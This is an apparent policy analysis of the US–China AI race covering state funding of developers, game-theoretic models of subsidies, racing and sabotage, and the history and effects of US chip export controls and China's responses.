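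State investors contributed a larger share of DeepSeek's second round, in October, which raised 105.5 billion yuan (about $15.8 billion). The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reported that the investors included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions. *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (东方财富网, 2026), citing The Information's figures, put the state's share of the money at 27%, up from 2% in June. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) lists China Mobile, China Telecom and CITIC Securities among the investors and says that no investor in this round received voting rights. Investors in the round received about 17% of DeepSeek in total, so state investors received a little under 5% of the company.

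Some of that money may not be a subsidy, since a state-owned telecoms company can buy shares in DeepSeek because it expects to profit. DeepSeek also raised nearly twice its initial target, according to Mint's *Chinese AI startup DeekSeek raises $15 billion ahead of potential IPO*, so private investors might have supplied the money if the state had not.

The British government supports AI development at home, although the country's best-known AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company. Its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 called for publicly owned computing capacity to grow at least twentyfold by 2030. It also proposed "AI Growth Zones", where data centres would get planning permission and electricity sooner. The government has spent £225 million on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with more than 5,000 Nvidia chips. These measures help British researchers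 and attract foreign data centres, but they are too small to create a British rival to OpenAI.

### How much public money changes

Private investors have put far more money into American developers than any government has. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic raised $65 billion in May, according to Outlook Business.

| Money | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's funding round | March 2026 | $122 billion |
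| Anthropic's funding round | May 2026 | $65 billion |
| All 43 US government equity deals | since January 2025 | about $30 billion |
| China's national AI fund, total capital | early 2025 | $8.2 billion |
| State investors' share of DeepSeek's second round | October 2026 | about $4.3 billion |

If Washington had given its entire $30 billion to OpenAI and Anthropic, they would have had 16% more than the $187 billion they raised in those two rounds. The Institute for Progress's figures imply that compute doubles in a little over three months. If the companies' compute had also grown by 16%, they would have gained about three weeks at that rate. The gain would probably have been smaller, because both companies also have revenue and earlier investments to draw on.

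The same calculation gives a larger gain for DeepSeek. State investors made its second funding round 37% larger than it would otherwise have been, which would amount to about six weeks if compute grew in proportion. But export controls make it harder for DeepSeek than for OpenAI to turn money into compute. Subsidies to domestic chipmakers may eventually help Chinese developers more than direct subsidies, though new chip factories take years to build.

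Government help can do more when something other than money is holding a developer back. If a company has a building full of chips and no grid connection, a permit that brings the connection forward by six months gives it six more months of use from those chips. Issuing the permit may cost the government very little, and private investors cannot do it however much they are willing to spend.

### Subsidies that drive out a foreign company

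In 1983 and 1985 the economists James Brander and Barbara Spencer showed that a government can sometimes use subsidies to move profits from a foreign company to a domestic one. Krugman's paper explains their idea with an imaginary passenger aircraft that both Boeing and Airbus could build. If only one builds it, that company earns 100. If both do, each loses 5, because the market has room for only one. All the customers are in other countries, so a company's profit is also its country's gain. Boeing has a head start and can commit first, so Airbus stays out.

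Europe then promises Airbus a subsidy of 10 if it builds the aircraft, whatever Boeing does. Airbus would now earn 5 even if Boeing also built one, so it will certainly build. Boeing would lose 5 by competing, so it gives up. Airbus then earns 110, including the 10 from European taxpayers, so Europe is 100 better off. The subsidy works because it convinces Boeing that Airbus will not withdraw.

Krugman doesn't work through the case in which America responds with its own subsidy, but the result follows from his figures. If each government pays its company 10, both companies build and each makes a profit of 5, leaving each country with a net loss of 5.

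| Who subsidises | Who builds | America's gain | Europe's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Boeing | 100 | 0 |
| Europe only | Airbus | 0 | 100 |
| America only | Boeing | 100 | 0 |
| Both | Both | −5 | −5 |

On these figures, a government that was sure its rival would keep paying should stop, since getting nothing is better than losing 5. But both might continue because each expects the other to give up first. The example also leaves out security. If leaders believe that having no frontier developer of their own would harm the country's security by more than 5, they will keep paying for a company that would lose money without subsidies. Both companies profit while the subsidies last, so they will lobby for more.

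A subsidy is less powerful in AI than in the imaginary aircraft market. The aircraft subsidy works only if the foreign company leaves the market, and no AI subsidy so far comes close to making OpenAI or Alibaba leave. The AI market also has room for several developers, and Krugman notes that when there are four or five competitors, a subsidy mostly lowers prices for foreign customers. Chinese open-weight models are an extreme example, since they are free.

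Krugman also distinguishes knowledge that stays in one country from knowledge that foreign companies can obtain by taking a product apart. A government has a reason to compete only for knowledge that stays at home. Some AI knowledge stays with engineers who work near each other, but distillation lets rivals obtain much of the rest. Subsidising one industry also raises costs for others. If a country builds data centres as fast as it can, its other industries will have to compete with them for electricity and electricians.

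### RAND's model of the race

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), of the American research organisation RAND, ask in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* when two countries would both choose to hurry. In their model, each country picks either a baseline strategy or an accelerated strategy that is faster but gives less priority to reducing risk. The countries choose at the same time, and exactly one of them will develop AGI.

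The winner receives A and the other country receives B. If both choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as losing control of the AI or a war between great powers.

If, for illustration, A is 100, B is 20, x is 0.3 and c is 10, one country has the following expected payoffs.

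| | Rival stays at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country stays at baseline | 60 | 34 |
| Country accelerates | 66 | 50 |

The country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. Its rival faces the same choice, so both accelerate and each gets 50, although each would have got 60 if both had stayed at baseline. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

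The dilemma arises whenever (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. The left side is what a country gains from a better chance of winning, which is 0.2 × 80 = 16 in the example. If c rose to 20, accelerating alone would yield only 56, so a country that trusted its rival to stay at baseline would stay there too. If it expected its rival to accelerate, it would still accelerate, because it would lose the 20 either way. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress verification, so that each country can know what the other is doing.

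The result also changes if the loser can copy the winner. If copying raises B from 20 to 60, the gain from a better chance of winning falls to 0.2 × 40 = 8. That is less than the original cost of 10, so restraint becomes possible. *Sabotage or Subsidy* acknowledges that an advantage for followers could change the game in this way.

The race can also be modelled as lasting many rounds, with some chance that AGI arrives in each one. Restraint is then easier if AGI seems far off and careful development earns more in the meantime. But if faster development is more profitable even before AGI arrives, which is close to what supporters of industrial policy claim, mutual restraint is harder for countries that choose a strategy at the start and keep to it. Countries that watch each other and punish acceleration might still sustain restraint, provided that AGI remains unlikely in any one round and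 both countries earn more when both hold back than when both accelerate.

The model leaves out sabotage, such as damaging a rival's data centre, so it cannot show that governments will choose support over sabotage. A country whose rival accelerates can only keep up or accept a lower chance of winning. Accelerating is also not the same as subsidising, since a government could pay for both more compute and more safety research. The model does explain why a government that fears losing might speed up its own developers even though it believes the race is dangerous.

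### Whether support turns into control

Governments that support private companies may soon want control over them too. Some writers expect "soft nationalization", in which a state gradually gains control of developers without taking them over. It can require them to report large training runs, approve their customers, appoint people to their boards or make them give priority to military work. If the state gains enough control, subsidising a company differs little from running a state project.

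*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a 2026 essay in the Cairo Review, predicts three stages in the United States before formal nationalisation becomes a serious option. The government first demands information about models and training runs, then decides who may use the most capable models and on what conditions, and finally brings developers into classified work and controls some of their access to chips and power. According to the essay, the first stage has begun. A June 2026 executive order asks developers to give the government access to new models 30 days before release, but compliance is voluntary.

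Two disputes with Anthropic suggest that Washington will seek control even over companies it hasn't subsidized. Early in 2026 the Pentagon objected to the company's refusal to let its Claude models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Later the government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model because of a reported way around its safeguards, which the company considered a limited problem. The government had influence because it was an important customer and was responsible for national security, even though it owned no part of Anthropic. A developer therefore could not expect to stay independent simply by refusing public money.

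Government stakes in companies have so far brought less control than their critics might expect. The US government has no seat on Intel's board, and the state investors in DeepSeek's second round have no voting rights. Zhang argues that a stake could even make a government more lenient, because strict safety or competition rules would reduce the value of its own shares.

Full nationalisation would also be a slow and expensive way to win a race. In the United States it would raise constitutional questions, and the government would have to separate the developers from the cloud companies that own many of their data centres. Beijing could take over a company more easily, but it already strongly influences private firms through licences, purchasing and the allocation of compute. The Cairo Review argues that a takeover could drive away the researchers who make a Chinese developer valuable.

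Government conditions can slow a company down even without a takeover. Zhang sees the state's investment in DeepSeek partly as a way to tie its models to Chinese hardware. DeepSeek is moving more of its training to Huawei's chips but still relies on Nvidia's for the most complex work. If Beijing pushes it to switch before Huawei's chips are good enough, DeepSeek's models may improve more slowly for a time, but the company would also be less vulnerable to American export controls.

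The Cairo Review lists events that could push Washington towards much tighter control of America's AI developers, including a Chinese breakthrough or evidence that a rival had combined frontier models with its military systems. Either would also strengthen the case for sabotage. A president who had just taken charge of America's developers because of a Chinese breakthrough would probably also ask the intelligence agencies what they could do about China's developers.

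## Export controls as a middle course

A government that does not want to attack a foreign data centre can still block chip sales to it. Like sabotage, export controls are meant to slow the rival down, but officials announce them in public, base them on domestic law and rely on trade instead of force. The US rule of November 2026 on rented chips, for example, came with 60 days for public comment.

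Export controls also help a country's own developers, much as a subsidy would. AI chips are scarce, so a chip that a Chinese company cannot get usually goes to another customer, most often an American one. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* describes data centres in Malaysia that were about to lose their Chinese tenants and might have to cut prices to attract American ones. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company that rents chips to ByteDance, wants American companies to make up at least 70% of its clients by mid-2027.

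But export controls cost some American companies a lot of money. Nvidia, which designs the leading AI chips, loses sales in China and spent years lobbying against strict limits. Such powerful domestic opposition, which subsidies rarely face, helps explain why the US government has changed its position on controls so often.

### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which goods need an export licence. For AI chips it relies mainly on performance thresholds. The most important measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. If a chip exceeds the limit, the seller must apply for a licence, and BIS either considers the application on its merits or starts by presuming it will refuse.

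Chip designers can build products that fall just below a threshold. The first rule, in October 2022, restricted chips that combined fast calculation with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections and sold the resulting chips in China as the A800 and H800. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought about 237,000 of them before BIS restricted these chips too. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the calculating power of its H200 but very fast memory, making it weak for training models but good for running them. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s. More recently, according to 80,000 Hours, Chinese companies have bought over a million Nvidia gaming and design graphics cards, which also fall just under the limits.

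Controls on machines and parts limit what China can make for itself. The US and Dutch governments have kept ASML's best chipmaking machines out of China since 2019, and US rules have banned sales of fast memory to the country since December 2024. Only about 16% of the AI chips Huawei is making in 2026 use Chinese memory. For the rest, Huawei depends on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes.

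Nvidia designs advanced chips in California, but TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and many never pass through the United States. The US government claims authority over them through the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. According to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*, a January 2025 BIS rule would have extended this authority to the weights of some closed models trained abroad on such chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the Trump administration has since dropped the control on weights but kept the worldwide rule on chips.

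Export controls depend on where a buyer is headquartered as well as where it is located. According to BIS guidance summarised in Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), a seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere outside the United States. Until November 2026, however, the same company could rent those chips from a foreign data centre that owned them.

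### Four years of tightening and loosening

The Biden administration mostly tightened the controls. In October 2023 it lowered the performance limits, restricted exports to parts of the Middle East and covered the overseas branches of Chinese companies. In January 2025 it announced a worldwide licensing system, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Days before the system was due to start in May 2025, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules* says this left a gap in which data centres multiplied in countries such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent them.

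The Trump administration also reversed itself on direct sales. It stopped exports of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). This gave the government a financial interest in sales that its controls were meant to prevent.

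BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) stated that BIS would now consider each application on its merits if a chip's TPP was below 21,000 and its memory speed was below a set limit. Sellers had to certify that American customers would suffer no delays and that shipments to China would not exceed half of those to the United States. An independent American laboratory had to test the chips. Oddly, BIS might let a Chinese company import an H200 into China, but it would still presume refusal if the company wanted the same chip for a data centre in Malaysia. Reuters reports that between December 2025 and May 2026 the administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies.

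The US government had meanwhile left overseas rental of AI chips largely unrestricted. In May, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, suggested that officials probably did not yet see it as an imminent threat. In November, BIS (2026) announced a rule "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this unusual phrase as a sign of disagreement within the government.

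Under the new rule, which took effect on 19 November, a data centre anywhere in the world needs a US licence to provide "significant" compute to Chinese-headquartered companies. The threshold is a total TPP of 12 million. About 570 chips at the 21,000 TPP limit would reach it, which is a small number for a frontier developer. Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or drop their Chinese customers. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned.

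Chinese companies still have some ways around the controls. They can rent chips inside the United States, although Carnegie thinks they avoid doing so because Washington can watch them more easily there. They can also use foreign data centres for commercial work such as recommending videos. Alibaba and ByteDance run businesses of this kind and also train advanced models, so inspectors will have to find out what each cluster is used for.

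The legal basis for the rule is also open to challenge. BIS had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and had asked Congress for a law giving it authority over the practice. A foreign data centre operator that stands to lose its biggest customer could cite both facts in court.

The politics were also unsettled. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and the best-known opponent of the controls, resigned in November amid revelations of an affair with a former executive of a company under investigation for suspected chip smuggling. He returned 11 days later. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require foreign cloud companies to use software that checks where its chips are, according to Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación para evitar el desvío de chips* (2026). Huang testified to a Senate committee three days later. Congress was considering the Chip Security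 Act, which would make location checks compulsory. Nvidia had opposed the bill.

### What the controls have done to China's compute

Before the November rule, ChinaTalk estimated that the compute available to China was equal to about 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly an eighth of the world's total.

| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 36% |
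| Made in China | 904,000 | 32% |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | about 460,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 16% |

About two-thirds of the total therefore depended on foreign chips, and more than half came from renting or smuggling. The controls had made American chips harder for China to get without making the country independent of them.

ChinaTalk's estimate is rough, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. It raised one part of the estimate, the amount smuggled in 2025, from 240,000 H100-equivalents to 312,000 after US prosecutors charged people linked to the server maker Super Micro with diverting about $2.5 billion of technology to China. Epoch AI estimates that a total of 660,000 had been smuggled by the end of 2025, but thinks the total could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

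Enforcement seems to reduce smuggling. According to 80,000 Hours, Malaysia began requiring export permits after Washington threatened to restrict chip sales to it, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. Smugglers may have found other routes, so total smuggling probably fell by less.

The United States has few inspectors, however. Mint reports that only eight export-control officers worked at US embassies in 2025, and one of them covered Southeast Asia. That December, an officer visited a warehouse in the region to check a company's Nvidia servers. According to an indictment, the company showed the officer dummy servers bearing stickers peeled from the real ones, which it had sent to China. The government planned to have 20 officers by the end of 2026.

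If the November rule works, it could remove a large part of China's compute. The Institute for Progress estimates that China rents about 24% of its compute abroad, while ChinaTalk estimates 36%. The institute's figures imply that halving a country's compute sets it back a little over three months. On that basis, losing 24% would delay China by about five or six weeks, and losing 36% by about two months. If China lost both the 24% and the 22% that the institute estimates it gets through smuggling, the delay would be nearly three months.

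These averages probably understate the harm to the best Chinese developers. Carnegie finds that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubts that chips so far away are much use for large-scale training, but the companies' apparent reliance on them suggests otherwise. People familiar with Moonshot also expect a much longer delay than the averages imply. They may be exaggerating, since a company has reason to blame US restrictions for a late product, but investors took the threat seriously. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) reported that shares in Z.ai and another developer, MiniMax, fell by more than 6% after the announcement.

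Chinese models have also trailed American ones for as long as the controls have existed, by about seven months on average. A shortage of compute is a plausible cause, but Chinese developers also have much less money. The six leading ones earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, so part of the gap would probably exist even if China could buy every chip it wanted.

### Time bought, or a stronger rival

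The argument that controls have bought time rests mostly on how few chips China can make. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, against 6.89 million for the United States, or between 1% and 2% of American production. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's output at less than 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and projects that it could be around 1% by 2028 if China cannot get foreign memory. Huawei's share would fall, even as the company improved, because Nvidia would be growing much faster.

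American developers have also promoted this case. Anthropic argues in *2028* (2026) that access to chips is the most important ingredient in developing AI and that the United States must stay ahead of China. The company would gain from weaker Chinese competition, so its support for controls is less persuasive than the production figures.

Critics reply that scarcity has made China a stronger competitor. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, points to Huawei's effort to rebuild the whole chip supply chain inside China and to DeepSeek's success despite the restrictions. It also claims that Eric Schmidt, who co-wrote the MAIM proposal, has more or less conceded that the controls failed. Huang argues that the controls hand the Chinese market to Huawei. Shares in SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, rose as much as 9% the day after the November announcement, which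 suggests that investors expected the rule to help the company.

It is difficult to show how much of China's chip industry exists because of the controls. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) describes a correlation between controls and faster Chinese production, but the Chinese government had other reasons to build chips. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) notes that Beijing had made self-sufficiency a top priority for many years. The controls probably increased demand for Chinese chips, because a Chinese developer that could buy all the Nvidia chips it wanted had little reason to struggle with Huawei's.

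The evidence that scarcity encouraged efficient software is somewhat better. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, says the restrictions pushed Chinese developers to get more from each calculation. This advantage would outlast the controls, but Chinese developers publish many of their methods, so American companies can use them too, and on far more chips.

Export controls could both delay China's AI development now and strengthen it later. If AGI arrives before 2030, China's current chip shortage matters most, because Huawei is unlikely to close such a large gap by then. If AGI arrives in the 2040s, a Chinese industry that no longer needs American chips could matter more than a few months' delay in the 2020s. The controls on chipmaking machines and memory are crucial to both outcomes. A ban on finished chips gives Huawei customers, but Huawei cannot make nearly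 enough chips to supply them without those machines and enough memory.

Selling China more chips is also unlikely to stop its drive for self-reliance at this point. When Washington approved H200 sales in January 2026, Beijing told its AI companies to hold off buying them.

### How China has responded

China has restricted exports of materials that the United States needs, which gave it bargaining power. By May 2025, according to the Cairo Review, it had retaliated against US controls with measures that included bans on critical minerals and rare earths. After Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in late 2025, China suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The two governments then seemed to follow an unwritten bargain in which the United States held back new technology restrictions and China kept exporting minerals. American officials complained that shipments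 of rare earth magnets were still smaller and slower than they expected.

The November rule strained that bargain just before Xi was due to host Trump at a summit in Shenzhen. China's foreign ministry called it economic coercion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted but also asked for talks, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Beijing could retaliate simply by letting its suspension of the mineral ban lapse on 27 November. The wider trade truce was due to expire in January, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

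More surprisingly, Beijing told Chinese companies not to buy the H200, which made their chip shortage worse. An H200 is about as fast as an H100 by ChinaTalk's measure. If most of the 900,000 chips that Washington approved were H200s, buying all of them would have increased China's compute by almost a third. Beijing was apparently willing to give up much of that increase to protect sales for Huawei and other domestic suppliers. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that China's leaders think AGI is imminent and will do anything to reach it first. They may instead expect a long contest, or fear becoming dependent on chips that Washington could cut off again.

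Beijing has also put public money into domestic suppliers, through its semiconductor fund and cheap electricity for data centres that use Chinese chips. In testimony to a US congressional committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan described an aggressive drive to make nearly all of the supply chain Chinese. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong told Bloomberg that China's priority was to end its dependence on the United States within two or three years. Epoch's projections for Huawei suggest that this timeline is very optimistic for advanced AI chips.

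### Why an attack might bring a different reaction

China has so far answered export controls mainly with its own trade restrictions, subsidies and threats that leave room for a deal. Yet Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, thinks the controls upset Beijing more than almost anything except perhaps Taiwan. China's response is evidence that a state can suffer serious and deliberate harm to its AI industry without using force.

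Export controls make it easier for Beijing to respond with restraint. It knows who imposed them and what they require, and it can hope to negotiate them away, since Washington has already reversed itself on the H20 and the H200. Chinese companies also have time to find other suppliers. A missile strike would kill people and destroy equipment, which no later agreement could undo, and Chinese leaders might consider a ban on gallium exports a humiliatingly weak reply. After covert sabotage, Beijing might not know whom to punish or whether the attacks had stopped.

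Export controls could still contribute to a violent crisis. The Cairo Review warns that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes those companies' chips. The controls reduce what China would lose from such a move, because they already cut its developers off from TSMC's best chips.

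## How the number of rival developers changes the choice

Export controls restrict every Chinese developer at once, but a cyberattack or a missile usually damages only one. If several companies in a rival country could build AGI, sabotaging one of them leaves the others free to continue, and they may hire its engineers. Support for domestic companies doesn't have this weakness, because an American developer that speeds up moves further ahead of DeepSeek, Alibaba and everyone else. Sabotage should therefore look worse relative to support as the number of rival developers grows.

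It is hard to know what to count as a separate developer, because two companies that compete for customers may train their models in the same data centre, where a single attack could stop both.

### Who gains from weakening one contestant

Economists have studied this problem in contests such as lobbying campaigns and competitions for promotion, where people can either improve their own performance or damage a rival's. Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, concludes that sabotage is a "small number" phenomenon, meaning that it occurs mainly when there are few contestants. Amegashie (2013), in *Sabotage in Contests*, a survey of this research, explains why. Weakening one rival helps all the other contestants too, so the saboteur does all the work for only part of the benefit, whereas a contestant who improves their own performance keeps the whole benefit.

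Suppose all contestants are equally likely to win and one of them eliminates another. With two contestants, the saboteur's chance of winning rises from 50% to 100%. With three, it rises from 33% to 50%, and the bystander gains just as much. With five, it rises only from 20% to 25%, while the three bystanders gain a total of 15 percentage points.

Governments differ from these contestants because they care about whole countries. An American attack on DeepSeek would help OpenAI and Google, as the US government would like, but it would also help Alibaba, which the government would not want. If the United States and China are the only contestants, the contest is as small as possible, and Konrad's result gives neither country a reason to hold back. The result matters more for countries that all fear the leader. If China and Russia both feared an American superintelligence, each would prefer the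 other to carry out the attack and suffer the retaliation.

The presence of many weak competitors also does little to protect a strong one. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015), another survey, finds that saboteurs mostly target the ablest contestant. If a contestant believes that one rival will beat all the others, it makes sense to sabotage only that rival. The evidence comes largely from laboratory experiments and sport. In judo world championships, for example, lower-ranked fighters committed more of the fouls that researchers counted as sabotage, and higher-ranked fighters were more often the victims. This is modest support for expecting a trailing country to attack the leader, because a government that does so risks a war, whereas a judo fighter risks a penalty.

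The choice may also depend on the value of the prize. In Amegashie's 2012 two-stage model, nobody commits sabotage while the prize is small, but once its value passes a threshold, contestants put all their additional effort into sabotage. If governments behaved like this, they would turn from subsidies to sabotage as they became convinced that AGI would bring world dominance. But in most other models, a larger prize increases both sabotage and effort to perform better, and even in Amegashie's, sabotage disappears when there are enough contestants.

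### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a government would lose 100 if a rival country built AGI. Each firm in that country has an independent 20% chance of success, and an attack on a firm halves its chance. An attack costs 1 to carry out and has a 30% chance of being exposed, in which case the attacker loses a further 20. The expected cost of one attack is therefore 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 7.

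If the rival has only one firm, an attack reduces the risk from 20% to 10%. This reduction is worth 10 to the attacker, for a net gain of 3.

If the rival has five firms, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67.2%. Attacking one of them reduces this to 63.1%, which is worth 4.1 to the attacker, for a net loss of 2.9. The attack is worth less than half as much as it would be if the rival had only one firm, because it makes a difference only if the other four all fail. On these numbers, attacking one firm is worthwhile when the rival has two (a net gain of 1) but not when it has three (a net loss of 0.6).

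Attacking all five firms reduces the risk to 41%, and that reduction is worth 26.3. The attacks cost 5 to carry out, and there is an 83% chance that the rival traces at least one of them. If the rival imposes one fixed penalty however many attacks it traces, the expected penalty is 16.6 and the attacker has a net gain of 4.6. If it punishes each traced attack separately, the expected penalty is 30 and the attacker has a net loss of 8.7.

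A government that expected a fixed penalty would still do best to attack every firm or none. Attacking two or three of the five firms produces a net loss, and attacking four gains only 0.5. Each further attack is worth more than the one before because fewer undamaged firms remain, and it also adds less to the chance of exposure.

Now suppose the government can instead spend 3 on a subsidy that reduces the risk of any rival firm succeeding by 15%, because the government's own firms are more likely to succeed first. With one rival firm, the risk falls from 20% to 17%, which just covers the cost. With five, it falls from 67.2% to 57.1%, for a net gain of 7.1. If the rival country responds with its own subsidy and the reduction shrinks to 5%, the net gain with five firms is only 0.4.

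| Policy | One rival firm | Five rival firms |
|---|---|---|
| Attack one firm | +3.0 | −2.9 |
| Attack every firm, one fixed penalty | +3.0 | +4.6 |
| Attack every firm, each exposure punished | +3.0 | −8.7 |
| Subsidy, rival does not respond | 0 | +7.1 |
| Subsidy, rival matches it | −2.0 | +0.4 |

More rival firms make a single attack a worse option and a subsidy a better one, as the argument implies. But the number of firms doesn't determine the best policy by itself. If the rival country will match a subsidy, which RAND's racing model gives some reason to expect, and will impose only one penalty for sabotage, attacking all five firms is the best policy in the table.

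A government could also combine sabotage with a subsidy. If it had already paid for an unmatched subsidy, attacking all five firms under a fixed penalty would add only 0.7, since the subsidy would have removed some of the risk the attacks were meant to reduce. The attacks would also carry an 83% chance of exposure, which few leaders would accept for so small a gain.

The example favors the subsidy by assuming that the same help for domestic firms cuts the overall risk by 15% whether they have to beat one rival or the fastest of five. If the subsidy instead cut each rival firm's own chance by 15%, from 20% to 17%, the overall risk from five firms would fall only to 60.6%. The net gain would be 3.6, about half as much as in the example.

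### Shared luck and shared suppliers

The five firms in the example succeed or fail independently, but real developers mostly use similar methods. If those methods can produce AGI, several firms may succeed at about the same time, and if they can't, all of them may fail.

Suppose there is an even chance that current methods can produce AGI at all. If they can, each firm has a 40% chance of success, and otherwise it has none. Each firm's overall chance is still 20%, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 67.2% to 46.1%. Attacking one firm is now worth only 1.3, because whenever that firm could have succeeded, another probably will.

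A shared input helps the attacker instead. If all five firms depend on the same chip supplier or power station, a single attack on it might halve every firm's chances.

| Policy against five firms | Independent chances | Linked chances |
|---|---|---|
| Attack one firm | −2.9 | −5.7 |
| Attack all five, one fixed penalty | +4.6 | −9.1 |
| Attack one shared input | +19.3 | +5.5 |
| Subsidy, rival does not respond | +7.1 | +3.9 |

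Linking the firms' chances makes every policy less valuable and turns the campaign against all five firms from a gain into a loss. The shared input becomes the best target by a wide margin if the penalty stays at 20. The penalty would probably be higher, though, because an attack on a power station would also cut off power to homes and hospitals. With a penalty of 60, attacking the shared input would gain 7.3 if the firms' chances were independent and lose 6.5 if they were linked.

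Research on team contests helps identify which input an attacker would choose. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a 2008 model in which each team aims all its sabotage at the other team's weakest member. This works when the members depend on each other's contributions and when extra effort by the strong ones adds less and less. An AI supply chain is similar, because surplus electricity cannot make up for a lack of memory. The developers themselves are not teammates in this sense, because any one of them might reach AGI alone. An attacker therefore has reason to attack the strongest developer but the weakest supplier. In China, the weakest supplier is probably the maker of fast memory, which American export controls already target.

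### Copying and third countries

An attack may not halve a firm's chance if the firm can recover by copying. Most leading Chinese developers publish their best models' weights, so a company that lost its data centre could restart from a competitor's model once it found other chips. It would lose its unpublished work and some time. If copying meant an attack cut a firm's chance only from 20% to 15%, the attacker would lose 2 even with only one firm to attack.

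Copying also gives Beijing a reason for restraint. Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models by distillation, so a Chinese attack on the leading American developers would slow Chinese companies as well. An American attack on a Chinese developer would leave the American models running for other Chinese companies to copy. Beijing's reason for restraint would be weaker if American companies succeeded in blocking distillation.

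Subsidies also lose value when rivals can copy the results. Against five independent firms, the subsidy in the example breaks even if it reduces the overall risk by about 4.5%. If copying cut the risk reduction from 15% to 7%, the subsidy would still be worth paying for, but a matching subsidy on top of that could easily make it a waste of money.

A third country might also overtake both rivals while they damage each other's projects, though this is not a serious possibility at present. *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, by the commentator Dror Poleg, charts a database of notable AI models and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computation used to train frontier models. The possibility could matter more in the 2030s. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that by 2031 China will own about 15% of the world's AI compute, Europe 5%, and other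 countries outside the United States 11%. Europe and those other countries would together have slightly more compute than China, but many governments would have to agree to pool it.

### The field in late 2026

Epoch AI counts six leading AI companies in China. Counting Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai also gives six, but others are close behind. MiniMax is already listed on the stock market. According to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips*, the search company Baidu released a new foundation model on 12 November, within days of a release by Tencent. The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* describes three large companies from other industries that have started building their own models. They appear to be the phone maker Xiaomi, the delivery company Meituan and the games studio miHoYo. Adding these five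 companies gives a broad count of 11.

The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and most observers would add xAI. Beijing would thus face about as many developers as the government in the worked example. The proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction usually refers to a state's project, but Hendrycks and colleagues also describe several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" as already under way. If Beijing threatened to sabotage only one of these, the United States would still have the others, so deterrence would require threatening all of them or something they share.

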